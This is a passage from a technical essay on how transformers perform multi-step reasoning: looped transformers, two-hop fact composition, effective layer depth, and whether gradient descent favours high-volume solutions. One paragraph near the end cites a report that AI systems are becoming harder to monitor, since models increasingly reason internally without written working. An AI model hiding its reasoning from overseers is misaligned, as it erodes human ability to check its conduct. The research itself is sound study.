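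This loop passes back only a small amount of information at each step. When a transformer processes a new token, each layer can use what the layer below it computed for earlier tokens, but a result from the last layer can return to the first layer only as a written token. Ouro's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so one token carries at most about 15.6 bits, while the internal state behind it is a list of 2,048 numbers. According to ICLR Blogposts, writing a token discards this extra information and commits the model to one line of reasoning. "Latent reasoning" methods avoid this, according to *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026), by keeping the intermediate steps as internal states, as looped transformers also do.

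Writing a token also replaces a slightly inaccurate internal state with an exact symbol, so small numerical errors don't carry over to the next step. But a wrong token affects later steps unless the model corrects it.

### What still limits long computations

Even if repetition takes no extra parameters, a long loop is harder to train. The gradient has to pass back through every run of the block. If each run multiplies it by a factor $a$, then after $r$ runs it has changed by

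$$a^r.$$

Each run of a loop uses the same weights, so it multiplies the gradient by much the same factor. Over 32 runs, a factor of 1.1 makes the gradient 21 times larger, and a factor of 0.9 shrinks it to about 3 per cent. In an unshared network the layers have different weights, so a factor above 1 in one layer can offset a factor below 1 in another. Zhu and colleagues began training Ouro with eight runs, but cut the number to four after the error spiked and the gradients oscillated. They suspect that the repeated runs amplified small disturbances.

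Geiping and colleagues limited the problem by sending the gradient back through only the last eight runs. This saves computation but gives less training signal for the early runs. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, sending the gradient through only the last half of the runs lowered the exponent from 0.45 to 0.38 in a comparison at smaller budgets. Geiping and colleagues also found that, at large scale, the loop trained only with a particular arrangement of normalisation layers.

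*Loop-μP* (2026) identifies a related difficulty. If 64 separate blocks of a residual network add unrelated contributions of equal size to the running sum, the total is typically about $\sqrt{64} = 8$ times as large as one contribution. A block looped 64 times tends to push in a similar direction each time, so the total can be up to 64 times as large. Keeping it stable requires scaling each contribution by about 1/64 instead of 1/8, so each pass through the block can change the state only a little.

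Errors can also build up in the forward direction. Suppose that imprecise weights add an error $\delta$ in every run, and that each run multiplies the existing error by $a$. After $k$ runs, the total is

$$\delta\,(1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^{k-1}).$$

If $a = 1$, the total is $k\delta$, so 1,000 runs require weights 1,000 times as precise as a single run does, which takes about 10 more bits per parameter. The step in the earlier example, with 100 parameters and 800 bits, would then need about 1,800 bits, still far below the 800,000 for separate copies. If $a = 1.1$, each parameter needs about 141 more bits for 1,000 runs, and the number of bits grows in proportion to the number of runs, as it does with separate copies. If $a = 0.9$, the total never exceeds $10\delta$, and about 3 more bits per parameter are enough for any number of runs. Repeating a step therefore adds few bits only if the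 loop doesn't amplify its own errors.

A loop that shrinks every difference also shrinks the differences that carry information. Its state settles, and further runs don't change it. Geiping and colleagues saw the internal states for many tokens converge to a fixed point, though others orbited or drifted steadily. A loop can remove small errors without erasing the result by rounding its state to one of a few values in each run.

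Ouro's scores fell when its loop ran longer than it did in the later stages of training. Zhu and colleagues trained a version of the 2.6-billion-parameter model to reason, and it scored 76.4 on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, with four runs of the looped block but only 39.3 with eight. The smaller model's score fell less, from 71.6 to 66.8. Accumulating errors may be part of the reason, but training also used eight runs only in an early phase and four after that, so the block was no longer trained to process its own output after the fourth run.

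Gradient descent may not by itself discourage long computations. Ouro has a gate that can stop the loop early. Zhu and colleagues explain that a gate trained only to reduce prediction error ends up using the maximum number of runs almost every time. Later runs usually predict slightly better at first, so they receive more training and improve further. To prevent this, they added a term that rewards the gate for spreading its choices over different numbers of runs. In a later stage, they trained it to favour stopping when another run would reduce the error by less than 0.005.

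Subtracting some reward for every token in a chain of thought creates a similar pressure, because the penalty grows in proportion to the running time, no matter how few parameters the reasoning needs.

Every run takes time and electricity, which gives developers a practical reason for such limits. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve the larger Ouro model, which then solved 26.7 per cent of the problems in AIME26, a school mathematics competition, compared with 3.3 per cent for Qwen3-4B, also after reinforcement learning. But Ouro's four runs take roughly four times as much computation per token as a single run would. With a fixed training budget, more runs also leave less computation for training on new text or training a larger model.

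## What transformers pay for several steps of reasoning

If a transformer answers a question without writing anything down first, it has to take every step in a single forward pass, with each step in a later layer than the one before. To answer "Who was the mother of the author of *Frankenstein*?", the model needs two facts: Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*, and Shelley's mother was Mary Wollstonecraft. Suppose the model has eight layers and identifies Shelley in layers 1 to 4. The weights that link Shelley to Wollstonecraft must then be in layers 5 to 8, because Shelley's name isn't in the model's internal state before that.

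One copy of each fact is enough for this question, but not for every set of questions. Mary Wollstonecraft's husband was William Godwin, and Godwin's daughter was Mary Shelley, so three facts form a circle:

| Question | Fact needed first | Fact needed second |
|---|---|---|
| Who was the husband of Mary Shelley's mother? | Shelley's mother | Wollstonecraft's husband |
| Who was the daughter of Mary Wollstonecraft's husband? | Wollstonecraft's husband | Godwin's daughter |
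| Who was the mother of William Godwin's daughter? | Godwin's daughter | Shelley's mother |

If the model stored each fact once, the fact about the mother would have to be in an earlier layer than the one about the husband, the husband's earlier than the daughter's, and the daughter's earlier than the mother's, which is impossible. To answer all three questions by looking up the facts, the model must store at least one fact twice. A model that can use any fact in either position needs roughly two copies of everything, and one that can chain $h$ arbitrary facts needs about $h$ copies. A looped transformer avoids this because its second pass goes through the same weights. A model with a chain of thought also avoids it, because it writes down the intermediate answer, such as "Mary Shelley", and starts again from layer 1.

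### Estimating the number of copies

Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, tested whether transformers learn facts twice by measuring how much a model of a given size can learn. They invented between 1,000 and 250,000 people, each with 17 relations to other people, such as a mother and a boss, and four properties, such as an employer. The relations were random, so a model couldn't work out one from another. The transformers had 250,000 to 15 million parameters, and most had four layers. They learned every fact as a one-step question ("Who is Bob's mother?") and saw ten two-step questions ("Who is Bob's mother's boss?") for each one-step question.

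With $N$ people and $R$ relations, there are three obvious ways to answer the two-step questions. The table leaves out the bits for names and properties, and assumes that a trained transformer holds about 2 bits per parameter, as earlier studies found:

| Method | Bits | Bits for 10,000 people and 17 relations | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorise every two-step answer | $NR^2\log_2 N$ | 38.4 million | 19.2 million |
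| Store each fact twice | $2NR\log_2 N$ | 4.5 million | 2.3 million |
| Store each fact once and reuse it | $NR\log_2 N$ | 2.3 million | 1.1 million |

When the models answered immediately, the amount they learned matched the prediction for two copies of each fact far better than either alternative. When they wrote down the intermediate person first, the amount was close to the prediction for a single copy. This is probably the most direct measurement of Pope's premise 4 in a transformer, because the extra parameters are used to repeat an operation the network already knows.

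The estimate's accuracy depends on the figure of 2 bits per parameter. On one-step questions alone, these models held about 1.6 bits per parameter, and the results for 12-layer models were less regular. The gap between 1.6 and 2 is smaller than the twofold difference between one copy and two, but the measurement tests the assumed capacity and the assumed number of copies together.

Johnston and colleagues also withheld some two-step questions from training. Without a chain of thought, a model could answer a new question if it had already used both facts in the same positions in other questions. It couldn't use a fact in a step where it had never seen that fact, even though it had learned the same fact as a one-step question. This is what one would expect if the model stored facts separately for each step. With a chain of thought, the models could always use a fact that they had never seen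 as a second step, though they were less consistent on other kinds of new questions.

However, they couldn't find the copies inside the network. They trained linear probes to identify the intermediate person from the model's internal states, but the probes did hardly better on models that answered new questions than on models that had memorised the answers. The evidence for double storage therefore comes from how much the models learned and where they failed.

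With only four relations per person, some small models never learned to combine facts. They memorised each two-step answer separately and got every new kind of question wrong, although they had enough parameters to do much better by combining facts. Combining facts also saves less here, since memorising takes about four times as many bits as storing one copy of the facts, rather than 17 times. Johnston and colleagues suspect that the models used up their capacity on two-step answers early in training and then couldn't learn the one-step facts without first getting worse.

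### Fifty times longer than memorisation takes

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 facts about 2,000 invented entities, 20 for each. The model saw every fact individually. For 95 per cent of the facts, it also saw two-step questions, about 7.2 per fact.

After 14,000 training steps, the model got over 99 per cent of the training questions right, but it had never got more than 9.2 per cent of new two-step questions right. Its accuracy on these approached 100 per cent after about 50 times as many steps. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. Wang and colleagues swapped internal states between questions and found that the lower layers looked up the first fact, producing the intermediate entity by layer 5. The upper layers then looked up the second fact, an ability that formed gradually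 during the long training.

Wang and colleagues explain the change by the number of items each solution stores. Memorising means storing 40,000 facts and about 273,600 two-step answers, while composing means storing at most two copies of the facts, or 80,000 items. When they raised the number of two-step questions per fact to 18, memorising required storing even more answers, and the model reached 96.7 per cent on new questions before it had finished fitting the training data. Stronger weight decay also sped up the change. Training's bias towards solutions that constrain fewer parameters thus favoured more serial computation here, because composing takes two steps in sequence and recalling a memorised answer takes one.

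The model never learned to combine the remaining 5 per cent of facts with each other. After two million training steps, its accuracy on these questions was still zero. The training data never required these facts in the upper layers, so the model didn't learn to store them there. It had plenty of room to do so. Eight layers of this width have about 57 million weights, which could hold some 114 million bits at 2 bits each, and one copy of all 40,000 facts takes only about 440,000 bits. When Wang and colleagues made layers 5 to 8 use the same weights as layers 1 to 4, the model began to combine the withheld facts, though much more slowly than the others.

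In August 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, repeated the experiment and separated the two positions. An ordinary transformer eventually made progress on questions whose first fact was new to two-step questions, but stayed near chance when the second fact was. A model that ran four layers twice did much better. The table gives its accuracy in per cent, for two designs of transformer and for both artificial symbols and sentences based on Wikidata, a public database of facts:

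| Looped model | Only the first fact is new to two-step questions | Only the second fact is new | Both are new |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, symbols | 97 | 97 | 84 |
| Llama-style, symbols | 99 | 83 | 54 |
| GPT-style, sentences | 98 | 79 | 66 |
| Llama-style, sentences | 98 | 74 | 62 |

The ordinary transformer made progress on questions with a new first fact, which conflicts with the results of Johnston and colleagues. Their models also had no loop, but couldn't use a fact as a first step unless they had seen it in that position. The results may differ because Johnston's models were close to the limit of what they could store and Zhang's were not.

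Zhang and colleagues think the missing copy is part of a wider mismatch between layers. When an ordinary model answers a one-step question, its lower layers find the answer, so its upper layers only learn to pass it on. In a two-step question, the upper layers receive the intermediate entity in a form they haven't learned to use for a lookup. Looping gives the second step access to the stored facts and also pushes the intermediate entity into a form the shared weights can use. The cosine similarity between the intermediate entity's state and the same entity's state in layer 1 was about 0 in the ordinary model and 0.81 in the looped one. The researchers also repaired much of the failure without a loop by training only the upper layers on the withheld facts, presented as internal states, which in effect gave those layers a second copy of the facts.

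Sharing layers may not solve the problem for facts that a model learns later. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that the circuit a weight-sharing transformer develops during grokking may transfer to new facts less well than expected.

### Two lookups side by side

In Wang and colleagues' second task, the model compared two entities, as in "Is Anna older than Ben?" This also takes two facts, but neither lookup depends on the other. A transformer uses the same weights at every token position, so its lower layers can find Anna's age at one position and Ben's at another using a single store of ages. The upper layers can then compare them. After grokking, the model did this, and it also generalised to the withheld facts because it needed no second copy of them.

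In a transformer, two parallel lookups can use one copy of the facts, while two serial lookups need two. With 10,000 people and 17 relations, the second copy takes about 2.3 million bits. Parallel lookups have this advantage because the transformer shares weights across positions, so a multilayer perceptron wouldn't have it. This supports Pope's claim about short parallel circuits better than the count of arrangements in the earlier section, which accounted for only about 9 bits.

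### From toy worlds to large models

Large language models have shown much the same pattern, with some complications. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts about who is married to whom and where the spouse was born. The training covered 693 pairs of facts and included two-step questions about 450 of them. For the other 243 pairs, the models recalled each fact and usually combined the two correctly in a chain of thought, but they did no better than chance when they answered immediately.

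The order of storage can't be the whole explanation. If each fact sat in a random layer, the two facts would be in the right order about half the time, so accuracy should have been around 50 per cent. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama by training the first facts into roughly the first 12 layers and the second facts into the next 12, but accuracy didn't improve. They suggest, as Zhang's group later did, that the form in which a model produces a name as an answer may not be suitable as input to another lookup.

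The models did better when one fact was real. For example, Llama learned that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, and then had to name Scala's creator, a fact from its original training. It got about 20 per cent of such questions right. The new fact came first and the familiar one second, which is also the combination that ordinary transformers managed in Zhang's experiment. Ordinary text may already have used the familiar fact as a second step, though nobody has checked this for these facts.

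Newer models can chain real facts much more often. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. The topics were unrelated, to make it unlikely that a model had memorised the combination. The models had to answer at once:

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
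|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model was at or near chance on problems that took four steps of reasoning. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt counted its answer as wrong whenever it returned any reasoning. There is a small chance that some reasoning stayed hidden.

Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two- and three-step question correctly, and over 75 per cent of four-step ones, when the prompt repeated the problem and included a table of the facts for each step. A model can look up a fact in its prompt from any layer, so it doesn't need a second stored copy. The contrast fits the idea that the main difficulty is recalling stored facts late in the forward pass. But matching entries in a table is also easier than recalling obscure facts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of needing a second copy.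 Models were also better at adding several recalled numbers than at chaining the same number of facts, which is expected if parallel lookups need fewer resources than sequential ones.

The table's results for Gemini and Opus 4 come from prompts with the numbers from 1 to 300 added as filler after the question. The filler raised Gemini's score on three-step questions from 18 to 34 per cent. It provides more positions at which the layers can work in parallel, but it can't add steps in sequence, because the filler is fixed text rather than the model's own output. Information still passes through each layer only once on its way to the answer.

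Chaining two lookups can be hard even when the prompt supplies all the facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models a prompt that stated three people's birth years, matched each person with someone else born in the same year, and asked for the birth year of one of the people in the second group. After training on a trillion tokens, models with 1.3 and 3 billion parameters did about as well as guessing among the three years, which is right a third of the time. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters reached about 50 per cent, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of this advantage. The same models almost always found a birth year that the short prompt stated directly. A model must therefore learn to pass the result of one lookup to another, which seems to take a great deal of training on ordinary text, whether or not the model also has to store facts twice.

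### How much depth do trained networks use?

The idea that deep networks mostly compute in shallow ways is older than large language models. Veit and colleagues, whose 2016 results on short paths came up earlier, wanted to explain why residual connections made very deep image classifiers trainable. *On residual network depth* (2025) recounts that other researchers soon beat a very deep, thin residual network with a much shallower, wider one. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) made a closer comparison by putting ten functions side by side in each block. Its 14-layer network, with 1.7 million parameters, misclassified 6.42 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images. Two versions of a 110-layer network, also with 1.7 million parameters, misclassified 6.61 and 6.37 per cent.

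Classifying these photographs doesn't require 110 sequential steps. But the designers fixed the depth of both networks, so the result doesn't show which solution training would produce in a network that could express both. The two networks also have equal parameter counts, so the shallower one's accuracy didn't come from using fewer parameters.

Language models also seem to build up results over only part of their depth. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time and measured the effect on later layers. Skipping a layer in the first half often had large effects. Skipping one in the second half changed the prediction of the current token but had little effect on later layers and almost none on the tokens that followed. The second half of the model appears to adjust the probabilities of the next token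 rather than compute results for other layers to use.

If the model worked through a problem step by step, harder problems should rely on later layers. Csordás and colleagues found no such shift when they compared questions that chain different numbers of facts and maths problems at several levels of difficulty, using 20 examples for each. In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) studied Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and found that larger models used more layers, but about the same proportion of them. Neither harder tasks nor training on long chains of thought raised that proportion.

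Later evidence is more mixed. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) found some signs that models use more layers to combine information as a chain of relations gets longer. The effect was strongest in models fine-tuned on the task without a constraint to preserve their general language ability.

The steps of an answer also don't always appear in order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) measured the first layer at which each entity in a chain can be decoded from the model's internal state. For three-step questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, the final answer was decodable at the last token from about layer 5 on average, and the two intermediate entities only from about layers 18 and 15. So the division Wang and colleagues found in a small model, with lower layers for the first fact and upper layers for the second, doesn't describe every correct answer in a large one. Some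 of those answers may come from memorised combinations, which need no intermediate step.

These studies fit the conclusion of Pope's argument better than its reasoning. Later layers do a great deal of fine adjustment, and deeper models generally perform better. If training had left those layers alone because more computation would constrain their weights, they should do very little. They may make fine adjustments partly because the training task rewards accurate probabilities for every token. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on maths problems, later steps did use later layers. The effect was stronger in a model with shared layers, and when the models didn't also have to predict the text of the questions. The analysis covered only four examples, so it only hints that the training data and objective influence how much depth a model uses.

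### Shortcuts through long computations

A transformer can sometimes do a long computation in few layers. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) studied automata, machines that have a fixed number of states and change state with each symbol they read. A lamp with buttons for "on", "off" and "toggle" is an automaton with two states. To find out whether the lamp is on after 1,000 presses, one can go through them in order, which takes 1,000 steps.

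A transformer can also combine the presses in pairs. Each press is a rule that gives the next state for either current state, and two presses in a row make another such rule. Two toggles, for instance, leave the lamp as it was. There are only four possible rules, so combining two of them is a small, fixed operation. One layer can combine neighbouring presses into pairs and the next can combine pairs into fours, so ten layers can cover up to 1,024 presses.

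Each layer reuses the same weights for all its combinations. At 800 bits per operation, ten layers therefore need 8,000 bits, instead of the 800,000 needed for 1,000 separate copies. For some automata, the number of layers doesn't have to grow with the length of the input. For example, if the lamp had only "on" and "off" buttons, the model could look for the last press. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* proves that such shortcuts exist for a very wide range of automata, and reports that gradient-based training finds them in practice.

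The same trick doesn't work for chains of arbitrary facts. A rule for the lamp takes 2 bits, one for each state. In a world of 2,000 people, the rule "go to this person's mother" is a list of 2,000 answers, which takes about 22,000 bits. To combine "mother of" and "boss of" before knowing whom the question is about, the model would need to process whole lists like this or memorise the two-step answers in its weights. This would explain why transformers can work out the result of 1,000 button presses in a few layers but have trouble chaining three facts.

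### A limit on depth and a preference for less of it

A transformer with 80 layers can't perform more than 80 successive rounds of attention before it produces a token, however it was trained. Balesni and colleagues cite proofs that transformers without a chain of thought can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve if their gates can take majority votes. They add that it's unclear how much this restricts models with more than a hundred layers in practice.

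A separate preference for shallow solutions would mean that training finds a solution with fewer steps even when the network has enough layers for more and both solutions constrain its parameters about equally. None of the experiments above quite tests this. In the work on automata, the network had far fewer layers than the input had symbols, so it couldn't go through the symbols one by one in a single pass. In the grokking experiments, training favored the deeper solution because it needed fewer stored items. The studies of Llama and Qwen show which layers matter, but not whether these models had a deeper solution available that would have predicted the training text equally well.

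The lamp could provide such a test. One could train a 20-layer transformer on sequences of 20 presses, which leaves room for both methods, and then examine whether it combines the presses in pairs or follows them in order. The pairwise method needs only five layers and therefore fewer copies of its operation, so one would have to adjust the number of parameters each method needs before concluding that the transformer is biased toward shallowness as such.

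Whatever preference exists, it hasn't stopped models from getting better at problems that people solve in many steps. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes a decline in several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor. One of its tests measures how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing out any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model in the test.

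We can't infer from this how many steps the model takes in sequence. A student works through a problem serially and may spend much of the time on failed attempts, whereas a transformer can try several approaches in parallel, recall more results, and use shortcuts like the one for the lamp. Better training can also place useful facts and operations in more layers. The number of parameters this takes grows only in proportion to the number of steps, and a large model has room for several copies of what it uses most. Johnston and colleagues' result is therefore a poor guide to what a large model can't do. It concerns how many parameters each extra lookup in a single forward pass takes, and the newer models may have more parameters or use them better.

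## Whether gradient descent finds the cheap solutions

Premise 1 of Pope's argument is that training favours functions that occupy much of parameter space. The theorems on weight norms matter only if training gets near the smallest weights. Gradient descent isn't designed to do either, because each step only reduces the error a little. Since 2020, several groups have tested premise 1 by comparing trained networks with random networks that fit the same data.

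### The same functions at similar rates

The closest match is *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* by Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020). They trained a dense network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, about 1.9 million parameters in all, to tell even digits from odd ones. The network learned from 10,000 images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and then labelled 100 others. They counted each possible list of 100 labels as one function, so $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, functions fit the training data.

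The researchers repeated the training a million times from different starting weights. They also took a million samples from an estimate of the distribution produced by drawing random weights and keeping only the networks that fit the training data. The two samples shared 913 functions, which made up 97.70 per cent of the training runs and 99.96 per cent of the random draws. For the most common functions, the two frequencies typically agreed to within a factor of ten. Trained networks mislabelled 1.88 per cent of the test images on average, and random ones 1.61 per cent. The two methods also agreed, though less closely, for convolutional networks on photographs of clothing and for a recurrent network on film reviews.

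Drawing random weights until a network fits 10,000 images is infeasible, so Mingard and colleagues used the formula for infinitely wide networks. The trained networks therefore matched a kind of learner in which the penalty for separate copies can disappear, as Novak and colleagues proved. The comparison also covers only outputs, as the earlier experiments on random networks did, so it can't detect discarded computation such as Pope's llamas.

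### Drawing networks until one fits

With very few training images, one can sample the random networks directly. Chiang, Ni and colleagues, in *Loss landscape is all you need*, called this "guess and check". They drew every weight of a small convolutional network uniformly between −1 and 1, and repeated this until the network labelled all the training images correctly. The network had over 10,000 parameters, and the training set had between 2 and 32 images from two classes. Some settings of the weights fit the training images but mislabel all 10,000 test images, so fitting them doesn't guarantee good results on new ones.

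The random networks did about as well on new images as trained networks with the same training error, measured on a continuous scale after adjusting for the size of the weights. But most of the random networks had a higher training error on this scale than the trained ones, and Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks do much better if one compares all the networks without matching them by training error.

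Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of the agreement to the starting weights. Using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, they got 83.6 per cent accuracy from training and 82.8 per cent from guess and check when weights started between −1 and 1. Weights this large give large outputs, so the error and its gradient are almost zero once the network labels every training image correctly. Training then stalls while the boundary between the classes is still close to the examples. With smaller, standard starting weights, training reached 96.3 per cent. The scale makes no difference to guess and check, because doubling the weights of a layer in this network only doubles the outputs.

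Peleg and Hein also used gradient descent to train networks found by guess and check, which already fit the data. Almost all of them improved on new images, so gradient descent moved away from the typical solutions towards rarer, better ones. Extra width helped trained networks but not random ones. Extra layers made random networks worse, while trained networks got worse or stayed the same.

### Does the gap close with more data?

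Guess and check soon becomes impractical, since random labels for 32 images in two classes are all correct only once in 4.3 billion tries. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) estimated the volumes for up to 600 images in ten classes with the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from physics. The algorithm moves through parameter space by changing a few weights at a time. Each time it visits a combination of training and test accuracy, it slightly increases the penalty on that combination. Eventually it visits all combinations about equally often, and the volume of each can then be calculated from its accumulated penalty. Some runs took over three weeks, even though each weight could only be 1 or −1.

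The table gives test accuracy in per cent for the simplest of the three networks, which had about 76,000 weights. "Random" means the most common accuracy among all networks that fit the training images.

| Training images | Digits: random | Digits: gradient descent | Clothing: random | Clothing: gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
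| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as the data grow. For digits, it fell from 30 percentage points to 13.5. But the random networks made 1.7 times as many mistakes on digits as the trained ones with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600, so by this measure the advantage grew. For clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The ratio for digits also fell, from 1.6 to 1.4, when training used small batches of images instead of the whole set at each step. So whether trained networks become more like random ones as the data grow depends partly on the measure and on the training method.

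The advantage may reverse with still more data. *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026) reports that networks typical of the volume of parameter space with low training error generally do better on new data than conventionally trained ones, especially for narrow networks.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) also supports premise 1. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images fits any 600 of them, but training on only those 600 never produced a network as good. The better networks had small volumes around them, as measured by the error on the smaller set. This would explain why training didn't find them. With more data, those volumes became relatively larger.

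The length of training may also matter. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares gradient descent to cooling a liquid so fast that it sets as glass. Training can get stuck in solutions that don't generalise, even though the ones that generalise occupy more volume. With suitable noise added to each step, training would in principle sample weights exactly as Bayesian inference does, but Scherlis and Belrose note that this would take unrealistically long. Volume may therefore predict the results of very long training better than those of short training. In the grokking experiments on two-step questions, for example, the solution that stored fewer items appeared only long after memorisation.

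### When volume has no preference

Gradient descent can also favour a solution with a short description when volume doesn't. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied how to recover a table of numbers from a few weighted sums of its entries. In their experiments, the table was 5 by 5 and every row was a multiple of a single row, so nine numbers were enough to specify it. The learner saw 15 sums and represented the table as a product of matrices, much like a network without nonlinearities.

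If two random matrices have a large inner dimension (the width), each entry of their product is a sum of many random terms. The entries therefore behave like independent draws from a bell curve, and the 15 sums don't help predict the rest of the table. Alexander and colleagues proved that as the width grows, guess and check, which keeps random weights that fit the data, does no better on new sums than random weights chosen without looking at the data. Gradient descent from small starting weights does recover the table. With greater depth, guess and check also works, because the product of many random matrices is close to a table with proportional rows. Under stricter assumptions, Alexander and colleagues proved that it becomes almost perfect as depth increases.

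In the wide case, premise 1 fails, but training still finds the solution that takes the fewest numbers to describe. So Pope's conclusion could be right for a network even if volume isn't the reason.

A preference for small weights is one possible reason. For a classifier that computes a single weighted sum $w \cdot x$, with labels $y_i$ of 1 or −1, Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent approaches the direction of the solution to

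$$\min_w \lVert w\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,(w\cdot x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{for every example } i,$$

provided that some weights classify every example correctly. Training therefore finds the least-norm direction without any weight decay. Deep networks are harder because a solution can have the smallest norm in its neighbourhood without having the smallest overall, and the norm theorems of Jacot and Musat concern the smallest overall.

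Nor would training have to prefer small weights if it did follow volume. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extend Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem about randomly drawn networks that fit the data to weights that can vary continuously. For a dense network of width $W$ and depth $D$, and $n$ examples whose labels a smaller network of width $w$ and depth $d$ could have produced, the error on new examples is at most about

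$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n},$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. With $w=10$, $d=3$, $W=1{,}000$ and $D=10$, the numerator is 300,000, although the large network has about 10 million weights. Madhow and Wang point out that nobody could feasibly run such a learner, so the theorem shows what volume could explain, not what gradient descent does.

The formula also suggests that extra steps may add less than Pope's sum implies. The factor $wWD$ is roughly the number of weights that the small solution constrains, and it includes all $D$ layers because even a layer that computes nothing new must pass the result on. The factor $d$ appears because small errors in the weights can grow from layer to layer. For some deep networks that limit this growth, the theorem gives a much better bound. So in a plain dense network, an extra step may mostly require the weights to be more precise, rather than require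 more of them to be constrained, though an upper bound can't prove this.

### Every step edits the last solution

Hänni and Vaintrob objected, in the discussion with Bushnaq, that gradient descent is a local search. Hänni compared it to evolution, in which wheels have been hard to produce although the idea is simple. Nothing guides a local search toward a simple solution if the partial versions leading up to it bring no benefit.

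Vaintrob put the objection in terms of volume. Each training step makes a small change to the network's current solution rather than picking the most efficient of all the solutions that fit the data. The final algorithm therefore needs a "learning story", a path of improvements that leads to it from a random start. Vaintrob concluded that in any interesting real-world case, training can't learn the solution that Bayesian inference would favour. Bushnaq agreed that what training can find matters a great deal, and described the volume-based account as a simplified first approximation.

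This doesn't contradict the close match that Mingard and colleagues found, because their experiment compares labels, not the algorithms that produce them.

### Parity: cheap but hidden

The clearest case of a cheap solution that training can't find comes from the hidden-subset parity task that Goel and colleagues studied. If we write each of the $n$ input bits as 1 or −1, the label is the product of the bits in the hidden subset $S$:

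$$\chi_S(x) = \prod_{i\in S} x_i .$$

If the subset has 50 of 100 positions, a circuit needs only 196 gates. Row reduction can identify the subset from slightly more than 100 examples.

Gradient descent gets almost no information about which subset it is. Let $f$ be the network's output and $g$ the rate at which the output changes with one of the weights. If we measure error as half the squared difference between output and label, the average gradient for that weight is

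$$\mathbb{E}[f g] - \mathbb{E}[\chi_S\, g].$$

Only the second term depends on the hidden subset. There are $2^n$ possible subsets, and their parities are uncorrelated with each other, which implies that

$$\sum_S \mathbb{E}[\chi_S\, g]^2 = \mathbb{E}[g^2].$$

A fixed total is thus spread over all $2^n$ subsets. If $\mathbb{E}[g^2]$ is 1, the term for a typical subset is about $2^{-n/2}$, or roughly $10^{-15}$ for 100 bits. Estimating the gradient from $m$ random examples gives an error of about $1/\sqrt{m}$, so it takes about $2^n$ examples, or $10^{30}$ for 100 bits, to distinguish the term from the error. With fewer examples, training moves in much the same way whichever subset is the right one.

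A learner that followed volume wouldn't have this problem. If each gate takes 800 bits, and we ignore the weights needed to keep unused neurons inactive, the circuit takes about 157,000 bits. The error bound of Valle-Pérez and colleagues then guarantees an error below 10 per cent after about a million examples. Premise 1 therefore predicts success on a task where gradient descent fails.

Short parities are much easier to learn. There are only 161,700 ways to choose 3 positions out of 100, so the total is divided among fewer parities, and a few hundred thousand examples may be enough. Looping the network doesn't by itself help with long parities, because the calculation holds however $f$ uses its weights. Goel and colleagues' recurrent network learned parity because its algorithm was found by chance, not by gradient descent. Training on intermediate results does help, because each step then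 combines only two bits. Vaintrob adds that a network that understood language and logic could also solve parity efficiently, but by an indirect route that wouldn't lead it to the solution with the most volume.

### When sharing makes the search possible

Most functions are easier than parity because parts of the input give hints about the answer. The majority vote of three bits, for example, equals

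$$\tfrac12\,(x_1 + x_2 + x_3) - \tfrac12\,x_1x_2x_3 .$$

The first three terms each depend on one bit, so the network can improve by using any single bit. These terms are low-frequency components, and a product of many bits is a high-frequency component. A long parity is a product of many bits, so it has no low-frequency components.

In *Weight Sharing is Crucial to Succesful Optimization* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz and co-authors proved that such hints aren't always enough. For a family of convolutional architectures, training needs the target function to have some low-frequency components, but only a network with weight sharing can use them. Their experiments supported this in a more general setting.

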